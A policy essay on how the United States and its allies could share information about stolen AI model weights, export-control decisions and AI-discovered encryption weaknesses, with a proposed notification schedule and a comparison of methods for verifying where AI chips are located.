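Suppose an American frontier developer runs a data centre in Japan with 9,000 H100s. Each chip has a TPP of about 16,000, so the total is about 144 million, which is 12 times what a data centre may provide to Chinese-owned companies before its suppliers need a licence. But the developer uses every chip itself, and Japan is not on BIS's new licence list, so BIS never had to approve the shipments.

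A Dutch state fund owns 12 per cent of the developer and sends an observer to its board meetings. CFIUS cleared the investment under a mitigation agreement that keeps the observer away from model weights.

On Monday 5 April 2027 the developer discovers that somebody has copied the weights of its best model from Japan to a rented server in Malaysia. Because the theft has injured nobody, the EU's Code of Practice is the only transparency rule that might require a report, and the report would go to the AI Office. No transparency law discussed so far requires anyone to tell the Japanese police, who could secure the data centre's records, or the Malaysian police, who could seize the server.

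### What adversaries could learn

Governments publish most thresholds because exporters need to know them. A Chinese company can already read the limit of 12 million TPP in BIS's rule, so it learns nothing new if American officials share that limit with Japanese officials.

The premise does hold for thresholds that governments keep secret. The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, according to an Axios report relayed in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models.

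A list of such decisions can reveal roughly where the line is, even though one alone reveals little. Suppose officials restrict models according to their scores on a hacking test, and they send an ally ten past decisions with the scores attached. If the highest score they allowed was 61 per cent and the lowest they restricted was 64 per cent, anyone who obtained the list would know the line to within three points. A sharing duty should therefore leave out test scores and bulk records of past cases.

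Hoefer notes that no published standard links the government's test findings to particular restrictions, so developers cannot tell in advance what would get a model restricted. Publishing a standard would help them and largely remove this objection to sharing, but adversaries would then also know how capable a model they could still expect to access.

Intelligence needs more protection. If BIS refuses a licence for a buyer whom nobody had publicly suspected, the buyer may guess that someone has read its messages. The buyer learns of the refusal whether or not an ally does, so officials must protect the evidence behind it. They already have practice separating evidence from the reasons they can give. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls had a right to see the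 unclassified evidence and respond to it. Kilcrease recommended similar treatment for American investors if the government stopped their deals in China.

An allied government is hardly a greater danger than the company officials have just refused, so the objection to sharing unclassified reasons is weak. It remains strong for intercepted messages, informants' names and any detail that only a secret source could have supplied.

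### Leaks, rival firms and silence

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the list of recipients should be short. To use an invented figure, if each recipient had a 2 per cent chance of leaking a file within a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent with three recipients and about 42 per cent with 27, the number of EU member states.

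How much a leak matters depends on how long the information stays sensitive. The address of the Malaysian server is sensitive until the police have the machine, which might take a few days. A plan to put a company on the Entity List is sensitive until BIS publishes the listing. An account of how the thieves got past the developer's defences would help other thieves until every company with the same weakness fixed it.

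Keeping information at home does not make it safe either. Constantin also cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. If an adversary can steal a secret from the company that discovered it, withholding it from allies may leave them without information the adversary already has.

The worry about trade secrets is reasonable because many agencies that control technology also promote industry. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry licenses exports and subsidises Japanese chipmakers. The US Commerce Department has similar roles, so allies have the same reason to be careful about sharing their own companies' files. A rival could use the developer's training methods, chip designs, customer lists or detailed test results, but could do little with the date of the theft or a list of the thieves' tools.

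The Dutch stake creates a different commercial risk. If the developer's shares trade publicly, news of the theft could lower their price, and a government that heard early could sell before other shareholders knew. Secret security information can be valuable to investors. When officials and companies issued warnings about encryption in December 2026, cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity stocks soared, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

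Companies that might hesitate to tell one government about a problem may say even less if several governments could punish them for it. The developer would want Japanese police to find the thief, but it would not want Dutch officials to give European regulators an American audit that found problems with its passwords. A rule against using shared reports to impose penalties would reduce that fear if the receiving government could make its own regulators follow it.

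### Choosing the instrument

BIS could act fastest through a licence condition. It could require a company that buys chips to report thefts and agree in advance that BIS may pass the reports to the country where the chips are. If the company broke the condition, BIS could refuse its next application. But the developer needed no licence to send its chips to Japan, and BIS no longer controls model weights, so BIS would have had no licence to attach the condition to.

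CFIUS could use its mitigation agreement with the developer and the Dutch fund to make the developer report any unauthorised copying of weights. The agreement's terms must address a risk from the investment, and the thieves may have no connection with the fund. CFIUS could still justify the requirement, because on the first day nobody knows whether the observer was involved. Both parties could also consent in the agreement to the Treasury sharing such reports with Japan and the Netherlands. That would work well for this developer, but few others have such an agreement.

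A statute would cover every developer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would already send reports of stolen weights to the Commerce Department, so Congress would need to add only a short clause requiring the department to pass them on and giving officials clear authority to disclose trade secrets. Discussing outbound investment, Kilcrease argued that legislation is more durable than an executive order, because the next president can rescind an order. But Congress can bind only American officials, so the statute would not oblige Japan to share anything in return.

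Governments could bind each other with a treaty. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, concluded within months of the Chernobyl disaster, is a useful precedent. Under it, a country that has an accident must promptly tell others that may be affected what happened, when and where, and give them information that helps limit the harm, but it does not have to share its reactor designs.

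Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a much more ambitious treaty. Only countries whose regulation of frontier AI met international standards could import the most advanced chips, so governments that broke their promises would lose access to them. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build, and says the case for them would weaken if AI progress came to depend less on computing power. In the United States, a formal treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The President can make an executive agreement without that vote, but it would not override the confidentiality rules in American statutes.

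Agencies can also cooperate without a binding instrument. In 2024 the British testing institute examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes had only a memorandum of understanding. Such arrangements can be made quickly, but cooperation can also stop quickly, as it did when Britain temporarily lost access to new American models in September 2026.

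The best way to handle stolen weights is probably a statute that requires American officials to share information about thefts, combined with agreements that bind a few allies to do the same. Until Congress acts, CFIUS could put standard consent terms into new mitigation agreements.

### How companies and governments fail

A condition on a company and a duty on a government need different safeguards. A company usually breaches its condition by hiding something. The developer might take a week to decide whether the copying was "unauthorised", or send a report that omits the server's address. Officials can respond with audits, whistleblower protections and penalties, because they know which company owes the report and have power over it.

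A government is more likely to fail by doing nothing. Suppose the developer reports the theft to the Treasury on Tuesday, as its mitigation agreement requires, but the Treasury Secretary does not approve sharing the report until the following Monday. By then the thieves have wiped the server. The developer has met its obligation, and Japan cannot complain because it does not know there was anything to receive.

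Officials also have personal reasons to wait. An American official who discloses a trade secret without authority risks prosecution, while one who says nothing usually faces no penalty. Even if Japan learned of the delay, it could not fine the Treasury. Japan could stop sending its own reports, but that would leave both countries less safe.

European experience suggests that a legal duty to share information is not enough. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires national authorities to inform other affected member states of significant cyber incidents without undue delay. Data sharing was still a weakness in 2026, according to iTnews' *Poor data sharing undermining EU cyber defences*.

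The drafter can make it harder to withhold information through inaction by requiring that listed information go to the ally at the deadline unless a named official signs a refusal. Officials who followed the schedule would have clear legal protection, and doing nothing would break the rule. For CFIUS files, Congress would first have to allow the delegation that Kilcrease recommended.

### What to send, to whom and when

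A notice about the stolen weights could include the decision itself, the reasons for it or technical detail. For example, BIS might decide to restrict a company in Shenzhen because it holds the stolen copy. Knowing the decision alone lets an ally refuse the same company, but an ally that must justify the refusal to its own courts and exporters will usually also need an unclassified reason.

Technical detail is often the most urgent information to share, but a drafter should treat some of it as more sensitive than the rest. A duty could cover details about the thieves, such as the accounts and software they used, which help other governments to recognise them. Leaving out details about the developer, such as how its security works or how it trained the model, would avoid most of the harm, because those details help thieves and competitors.

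The notice should go to an agency that can act on it. In Japan that means the police and the national cybersecurity office, and the economy ministry only for questions about chips. In the Netherlands it should go to the cybersecurity agency, which could check whether the thieves got in through the observer's account. That agency should have to keep the notice from the fund. Malaysia has no stake in the developer and may have no sharing agreement, but its police need to know the server's address.

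Deadlines should run from when the developer discovers the theft. If the developer and then the government each had 72 hours, Japan might not hear for six days. A better rule would set a single 72-hour limit, giving the developer 24 hours to report and the government the remaining 48 to pass the report on. A short first notice makes this feasible. Under NIS2, companies already report in stages, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 and a final report generally within a month of that notification.

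Sharing decisions that are still under review is usually less urgent. Kilcrease notes that Congress can ask for a briefing on a CFIUS case only after the review ends, which has helped keep most cases out of politics. The same delay would suit allies, unless the investor is also bidding for a company in their country.

The drafter must also limit what recipients may do with the information. Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels ranging from red, for the individual recipients only, to clear, for anyone. A notice about the Malaysian server could start as red and become clear once the police had seized the server. Before any theft occurs, the Dutch agency would need to check whether freedom of information law or its duty to inform other EU members would force it to pass such a notice on, and tell Washington if either would.

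Every government will insist on some right to withhold information. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a government refuse to provide information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A clause that broad would leave the sharing duty with little force, because the government claiming the exception also judges whether it applies. A narrower clause would let officials withhold particular details but require them to send the rest. Each refusal would need a senior official's signature and expire after 30 days unless that official renewed it.

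### A schedule for the theft

The table shows who could learn what about the theft by 8 April 2027, by 20 April and within a year. It includes several requests that an ally might make but that should be refused. Each entry lists only the serious objections to it and omits those that do not apply or are too weak to matter.

| Recipient and information | Objections that hold | Decision |
|---|---|---|
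| **Within 72 hours** | | |
| FBI, BIS and Treasury: the developer's report, including server addresses and accounts | Less candour, slightly | Keep |
| Japanese police and cybersecurity office: the theft, and the thieves' tools and accounts | Leaks, until police secure the records | Keep |
| Malaysian police: the server's address, with a request to preserve its contents | Leaks, for a few days | Keep |
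| Dutch cybersecurity agency: the theft and the thieves' tools | Leaks, including to the fund | Keep, but bar it from telling the fund |
| Dutch government: whether investigators suspect the fund's observer | Intelligence; leaks | **Strike out** |
| All allies: full test results for the stolen model | Secret thresholds; leaks; rival firms; less candour | **Strike out** |
| **Within 15 days** | | |
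| Allied export agencies: the organisation BIS will restrict, one day before publication | Leaks, for a day | Keep |
| Allied export agencies: the unclassified reasons for the restriction | None | Keep |
| Allied export agencies: the intercepted messages behind the restriction | Intelligence; leaks | **Strike out** |
| Allied export agencies: the unpublished level of rented computing at which BIS opens an investigation | Secret thresholds | **Strike out** |
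| Japan's economy ministry: the number of chips and any unexplained use of them | None | Keep |
| Japan's economy ministry: a record of what the chips computed | Rival firms; less candour | **Strike out** |
| British testing institute: supervised use of the model on the developer's servers | Rival firms, slightly; less candour | Keep, with the developer's consent |
| **Within a year** | | |
| Allied cybersecurity agencies: how the thieves got in | Leaks, until other companies fix the weakness | Keep, after the fix |
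| Every earlier recipient: whether anyone found the copy, and whether the restrictions remain | None | Keep |
| Dutch government: audits under the CFIUS agreement | Rival firms; less candour | **Strike out** |

Striking out the test results would leave allies without a clear idea of what the thieves can now do. The first notice should therefore describe this in a sentence or two of plain words, for example that the model can find weaknesses in common office software and write code to exploit them. The British institute could learn more through supervised use, which would let it try the model with the safeguards off, as the thieves can, without receiving a copy that somebody else might steal.

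The entry on unexplained chip use matters because thieves who could copy the weights might also have used the data centre. Over a weekend, 9,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, enough for a lot of further training. Japanese officials can ask when the chips were busy without asking what they were doing. Belfield describes a similar proposed audit, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run.

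Giving allies a day's notice of the restriction is a compromise. Without notice, a supplier in another country could ship chips to the company in the hours before that country's government reacted, but with a week's notice, a leak would give the company time to stock up. Only governments that had agreed to impose their own restriction on the same day would need notice.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

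The schedule works for stolen weights because most of the sensitive facts lose their value within weeks. A weakness in widely used encryption is harder to handle, because a method of attack can stay useful for years and no country can replace its systems in 72 hours.

Encryption protects banking, messages and government networks by scrambling data so that outsiders cannot read it without solving an extremely difficult mathematical problem. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that encryption now relies on. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not regard them as an immediate threat to the public, and said that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share them.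 The companies are withholding their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries.

The findings Anthropic has withheld concern encryption that people rely on today. It has been more open about weaknesses that could do no immediate harm. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a shortened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption that outside experts considered impractical.

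The US government had known for some time. According to Constantin, Axios reported that the companies began private talks with the NSA and the government's AI testing centre in the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites.

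Other governments learned different amounts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. British officials could advise the public without revealing what the Americans wanted to keep secret, which is how a limit on onward transfer should work.

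Germany's cybersecurity agency attributed its advice to recent publications by AI companies and American agencies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026), though that does not rule out a private briefing. A European Commission spokesman said that Europe shared the American concerns and assessment, according to Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). But according to a Politico report relayed by the Serbian newspaper Kurir in *Amerikanci drže Evropsku uniju "u mraku"*, EU countries worried that Washington was not giving them full information, and their officials had to reassure the public without reliable facts.

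At least one private company, the internet infrastructure provider Cloudflare, was briefed. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that it could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Cloudflare handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, so it can improve encryption for many users at once. That is a good reason to brief it early, but there is also good reason to brief an EU government that runs its own classified networks.

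Most of the five premises are weak here. The weaknesses reveal no export threshold, and companies found them through their own research, so a warning would not expose a spy. The method used to find them might show a rival how Anthropic or OpenAI uses its models for mathematics, but an ally can replace its encryption without knowing the method.

The effect on candour is uncertain. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked the companies to suspend this research, and the companies' statement suggests that they are continuing. A company that expects such a request might wait longer before reporting its next discovery. The objection is stronger for requests to stop work than for sharing with allies, because the companies themselves want other organisations to change their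 encryption quickly.

The risk of a leak is much more serious. An attacker who obtained the method could use it against every system that still had the weakness, including systems in the country that leaked it. Even the name of the affected algorithm would help attackers, because it would tell foreign mathematicians and AI laboratories where to look. Adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later, so replacing the encryption will not protect the data they have already collected.

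That last fact also makes delay harmful, because each month that an ally keeps using weak encryption adds to what an adversary may eventually read. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the companies are right, secrecy protects the method only for a while, and an ally that was not warned could still be exposed once an adversary discovers it.

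A drafter can handle this by having officials share advice widely but the method of attack hardly at all. Within 72 hours of confirming a weakness, the NSA would tell the code-making agencies of a few close allies that it exists, which kinds of encryption it affects and roughly what an attack would cost. Within 15 days they would agree on what to replace first and brief the companies that can change the most systems. All other allied governments would receive the advice, without the explanation, within 90 days of the first report. Officials would keep the method secret until few important systems depended on the old encryption, and would review that decision every year.

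Allies would have to take much on trust, but a few of their own cryptographers could check the method at an NSA site without taking a copy away, so other governments could rely on more than one country's word. Independent confirmation matters to the public too. Caputo and colleagues describe mixed messages from government and industry that left cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat, and Whitehouse's statement helped by distinguishing the new discovery from Anthropic's published research.

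There is no neat way to stop an intelligence agency that learns of a weakness, or an ally that receives the details, from using it to read other countries' messages. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies find or keep them for their own use. There is no public evidence that anyone delayed the December warning to exploit the weakness, but a general right to withhold information on security grounds would allow such a delay. The duty should therefore let a government keep the method secret, but never the advice to replace a particular kind of encryption or its best estimate of how soon that must happen.

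European governments still need that estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, while the British and EU timetables allow until the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies may be able to move faster, or they may know something that would justify the expense of an earlier deadline. A finance minister in Berlin or Madrid cannot tell from the public advice which explanation is right.

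## Getting other governments to take part and checking compliance

No government has accepted a sharing duty like this one, so European ministers who want the US government's estimate can only ask for it. A government would need a good reason to sign, and some way to find out whether the others were keeping their promises. It would also need legal powers to act on the information it received, and most American allies have fewer such powers than the United States.

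### What allies can do under their own law

If BIS tells its allies which company in Shenzhen holds the stolen weights, each ally needs the legal power to cut that company off. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, compares these powers. A government may control listed goods, named recipients, any goods meant for a particular use, or services such as technical advice. The table shows the powers allies had in March 2025 ("WMD" means weapons of mass destruction).

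| | Listed goods | Named recipients | Uses | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Own list, beyond international agreements | Entity List | WMD and making advanced chips | WMD, read to include help with making advanced chips in China |
| European Union | Common list; cannot impose its own chip controls on members | None, apart from sanctions | WMD, some military uses, cyber surveillance | WMD and some military uses |
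| Netherlands | EU list, plus chipmaking equipment | None | As EU | As EU |
| Germany | EU list, plus 20 national items | None | As EU | As EU |
| Japan | International lists, plus chipmaking equipment | Firms linked to WMD or certain military uses | WMD | WMD |
| South Korea | International lists; could add items agreed by smaller groups, but had not done so for chips | Targets of UN sanctions | WMD | WMD |
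| Taiwan | International lists, plus 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Own entity list | WMD | None |

Germany could have refused the Shenzhen company a licence for goods on its control list. To stop the company buying other goods, Germany would generally have needed EU sanctions, which require every member state to agree. Japan could have listed the company only after linking it to weapons or certain military uses. Taiwan had the closest equivalent to the American Entity List.

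The allies also had no equivalent to the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology. Companies can exploit that gap by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chemicals bound for South Korea, and Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries.

Even so, Allen and Goldston conclude that the allies had most of the powers they needed. Allied officials told them that after Russia invaded Ukraine, their governments had used existing powers for restrictions once thought to need new laws. Money and willingness were often scarcer than legal powers. BIS had a budget of $222.4 million in 2024, almost twice what Germany planned for its export control office in 2025.

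Delay also weakened the controls. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September, respectively. China imported $5 billion of such equipment in June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. An agreement to act on the same day, as the schedule for the stolen weights requires, would prevent this.

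Several allies have tightened their rules since Allen and Goldston's comparison. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to its entity list in June 2025. The comparison had found no ally that publicly restricted Chinese AI or chip companies in that way. Since November 2025 the EU's common list has included quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment that Russia had helped keep off the Wassenaar lists. Japan has widened its controls on unlisted goods that could help a buyer make conventional weapons.

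Japan and Germany could not have copied BIS's limit of 12 million TPP under the powers in the table, because renting out chips is a service and their controls on services covered only weapons and some military uses. This gap matters less than it seems because American rules still apply to American chips abroad. Japan's main contribution would be access, since its officials can inspect a data centre in Osaka, which BIS officers can do only with Japan's consent.

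### Chips in return for regulation

Governments with fewer reasons to help Washington might join in return for something they want. Belfield proposes to reach a Secure Chips Agreement in four stages. First, chip producers and large buyers would record every advanced chip in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Second, auditors would randomly check who was responsible for each chip. Third, new chips would include security features such as location checks. Fourth, members would make chip imports depend on a country's regulation, as judged by an international agency.

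A country could not escape the condition by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated within a few years. Belfield also expects members to enforce the rule out of self-interest, since none would want a neighbour to attract careless developers the way tax havens attract money.

The main objection is that a few countries would decide who may have a technology that everyone wants. Belfield acknowledges that critics make the same complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that importers such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia might resent the condition. The United States would also be asking other countries to adopt national regulation that it has not enacted itself.

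"Chips for Peace" (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that member countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them, including through chip controls. A country with no AI industry could therefore gain from joining. But it would have to regulate immediately in return for benefits that might come much later, and it would have little power to make other members deliver them.

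O'Keefe's proposal is modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which also shows how sharing can go wrong. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Sharing finished AI services would be safer than sharing weights, because the supplier could still stop misuse. But it would also leave the recipient dependent on the supplier, which many governments disliked about the June order.

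"International Governance of Civilian AI" (Trager et al., 2023) proposes using market access to get governments to regulate AI. An international body would certify each country's regulation instead of inspecting individual developers. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries chips. Exporters in uncertified countries would then have a strong reason to press their governments to regulate.

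Aviation works in a similar way. From 2021 to 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration judged that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards, so Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States. But an aircraft is easy to identify at an airport, while a customs officer cannot tell whether a washing machine's maker used an uncertified model to design its motor. The importer might not know either. A ban limited to AI services and chips would be easier to enforce, but it would put less pressure on countries that sell neither.

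Certification suits a duty to share notices better than the other two bargains do, because the certifying body could check how quickly a government had passed them on. It would also remain somewhat effective if China began exporting chips good enough to weaken American leverage. For now, a narrower version seems more realistic, in which BIS publishes the reporting and inspection standards a country would have to meet to be exempt from licensing.

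### Microsoft, G42 and the United Arab Emirates

Governments have already tried this kind of bargain with one company. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the UAE, and both companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments in a binding agreement. *The New York Times* reported that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. The deal's published terms did not require the UAE to regulate frontier AI or report incidents.

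The assurances appear to still be in place. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud business Core42, said in July 2026 that an intergovernmental agreement had led to a "regulated technology environment", with physical protection against diversion and limits on who can use the systems. The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that he promised to keep these measures. This is the company's own account, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the agreement is not public.

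That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE from two groups of countries that raise weapons concerns to Country Group A:5, which includes close American allies. Exporters still need a licence to send the best chips there unless the recipient is an Emirati government agency, G42, Core42 or one of several approved American companies.

Commerce attributed the change to the UAE's support in the war against Iran and its importance as a trading partner, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Democrats see a conflict of interest because Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, was among the investors who agreed in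 January 2025 to buy 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict.

G42's access will end if it and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 10 April 2027, according to a clause quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the date as 6 April and notes that BIS can extend the approval. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a condition. The rule does not make clear whether incorporating in an American state would be enough or G42 would have to sell a majority stake.

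G42 is therefore a useful precedent for security conditions but a poor one for offering chips in return for regulation. Its safeguards probably made the July decision easier to defend. But a minister in Kuala Lumpur considering an AI safety law would see that the UAE had won better terms through military help, and that its leading company might have to become American to keep them. Microsoft may take its approach further. In September it announced a framework with four Gulf states (Combs, 2026, *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*).

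### Why other governments might stay out

The November chip rule extends licensing to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil. One reason for the licences is smuggling. The Justice Department has charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. BIS will consider the five countries' own controls when it decides on licences, but it does not appear to have said what would get a country off the list, so a government that wanted to fix the problem may not know how much improvement would be enough.

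Israel has more reason to feel badly treated, because it fought in the same war as the UAE. The November rule denies authorised status to Israeli chip designers but, as Holland & Knight explains, allows it for designers based in a Group A:5 country. An Emirati designer could therefore qualify, although Israel has a large chip design industry and the UAE has very little.

The June order gives allies another reason for caution. Within days, *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) described governments looking for alternatives to American models. An ally might also hesitate to report a weakness in an American model if Washington could respond by cutting off the ally's access.

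Congress may soon put more pressure on other governments. In early December, lawmakers cleared the Match Act, which targets China's purchases of chipmaking equipment, for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would affect ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. Threats can get governments to take part, but those that join under threat have little reason to volunteer information. In December 2024 the United States extended its rules to some South Korean products but left room for an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

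Allies also have to consider Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. More governments would join a sharing agreement if its members promised to help one another through such retaliation.

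### China's draft controls

China is also building rules similar to the American ones. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry". A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI".

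The draft distinguishes between using a model remotely and transferring the model itself, which Commerce treated alike in June. A programmer in Toronto could query a restricted Chinese model without this counting as an export, but sending the model to a Canadian data centre would need a licence. China is proposing to control something close to what BIS stopped controlling when it removed 4E091 in November.

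The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Allies that keep Chinese open-weight models as a fallback can therefore probably keep doing so, though Beijing could decide to hold back a future model. The commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. If preventing misuse is an aim, Chinese and American officials share at least one concern, and both will have to decide which models are dangerous enough to control.

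A Chinese company with a data centre in Malaysia might need Beijing's permission to give inspectors technical details of a restricted model. This problem would be less likely under an agreement that had inspectors ask only about the chips and the customers.

### Checking what companies declare

Under an agreement, the American developer with 9,000 H100s in Japan could declare each chip's serial number and location, and Japanese officials could compare the list with BIS's export records. If suppliers reported shipping 9,000 chips and the developer declared 8,700, officials would know to ask about the other 300. Comparing lists takes little work, but it wouldn't catch a dishonest operator who declares chips that are no longer there.

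Inspectors can visit to check whether chips are where their owners say they are. If 5 per cent of the chips were missing, checking 60 randomly chosen serial numbers would give an inspector about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent were missing, the inspector would have to check about 300 to have the same chance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could also install cameras to check that the chips stay in place.

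Inspections take time, and CFIUS made only about one visit for every six of its agreements in 2025. Inspections also work best with little warning. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits. An operator that knew the audit date could bring borrowed chips back for the day.

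Remote location checks would cover the time between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a software-based system with several dozen reference servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years, which is under 0.5 per cent of BIS's annual budget. The system times each reply, so a smuggler could not have a server in Singapore forward the question to a chip in Shenzhen, a round trip of at least 17 milliseconds. The main weakness is the secret key that identifies each chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

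The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

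Eastland reports that lawmakers have also cleared the Chip Security Act for the defence bill, with few changes. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42–0 does not force chipmakers to add location tracking. Commerce could accept audits instead, and would have a year to impose the requirement. Allies could therefore wait until 2028 for a system that might not include location checks.

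Officials cannot learn what a chip is computing from inspections and location checks. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and their power meters show when a site is busy. Software can use such signals to recognise AI training. Ansari cites a test in which the software was right 95 per cent of the time, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their activity.

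Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a country's data centres ran 1,000 large jobs in a year and ten were undeclared training runs. If the software were equally likely to miss a real case and to flag an innocent one, it would flag nine or ten of the real cases and about 50 innocent ones. Officials could use the results to choose whom to question, but they could not treat a flag as proof. A customer could also try to avoid detection by splitting a training run between several providers, which is becoming easier as training methods improve.

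| Method | What it can detect | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations compared with export records | Missing or unexplained chips on paper | Low | Now |
| Short-notice site visits | Chips that are not where the operator says | High for each site, mostly staff time | Now |
| Software location checks | Chips moved to another country | Under $1 million for the system (estimate) | Near-term engineering |
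| Data-centre reports and power records | Large customers and unusual activity | Low, since providers collect most of it already | Now, where providers cooperate |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | High, and needs new hardware | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

Allies could start with declarations, site visits and data-centre reports, and add location checks when chips support them. Built-in meters matter mainly for agreements between rivals, which would need precautions that friendly governments can do without, because each side would fear that the other had hidden a back door in the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, suggest fitting two security processors, one made by each side, so that the chip locks if their outputs differ.

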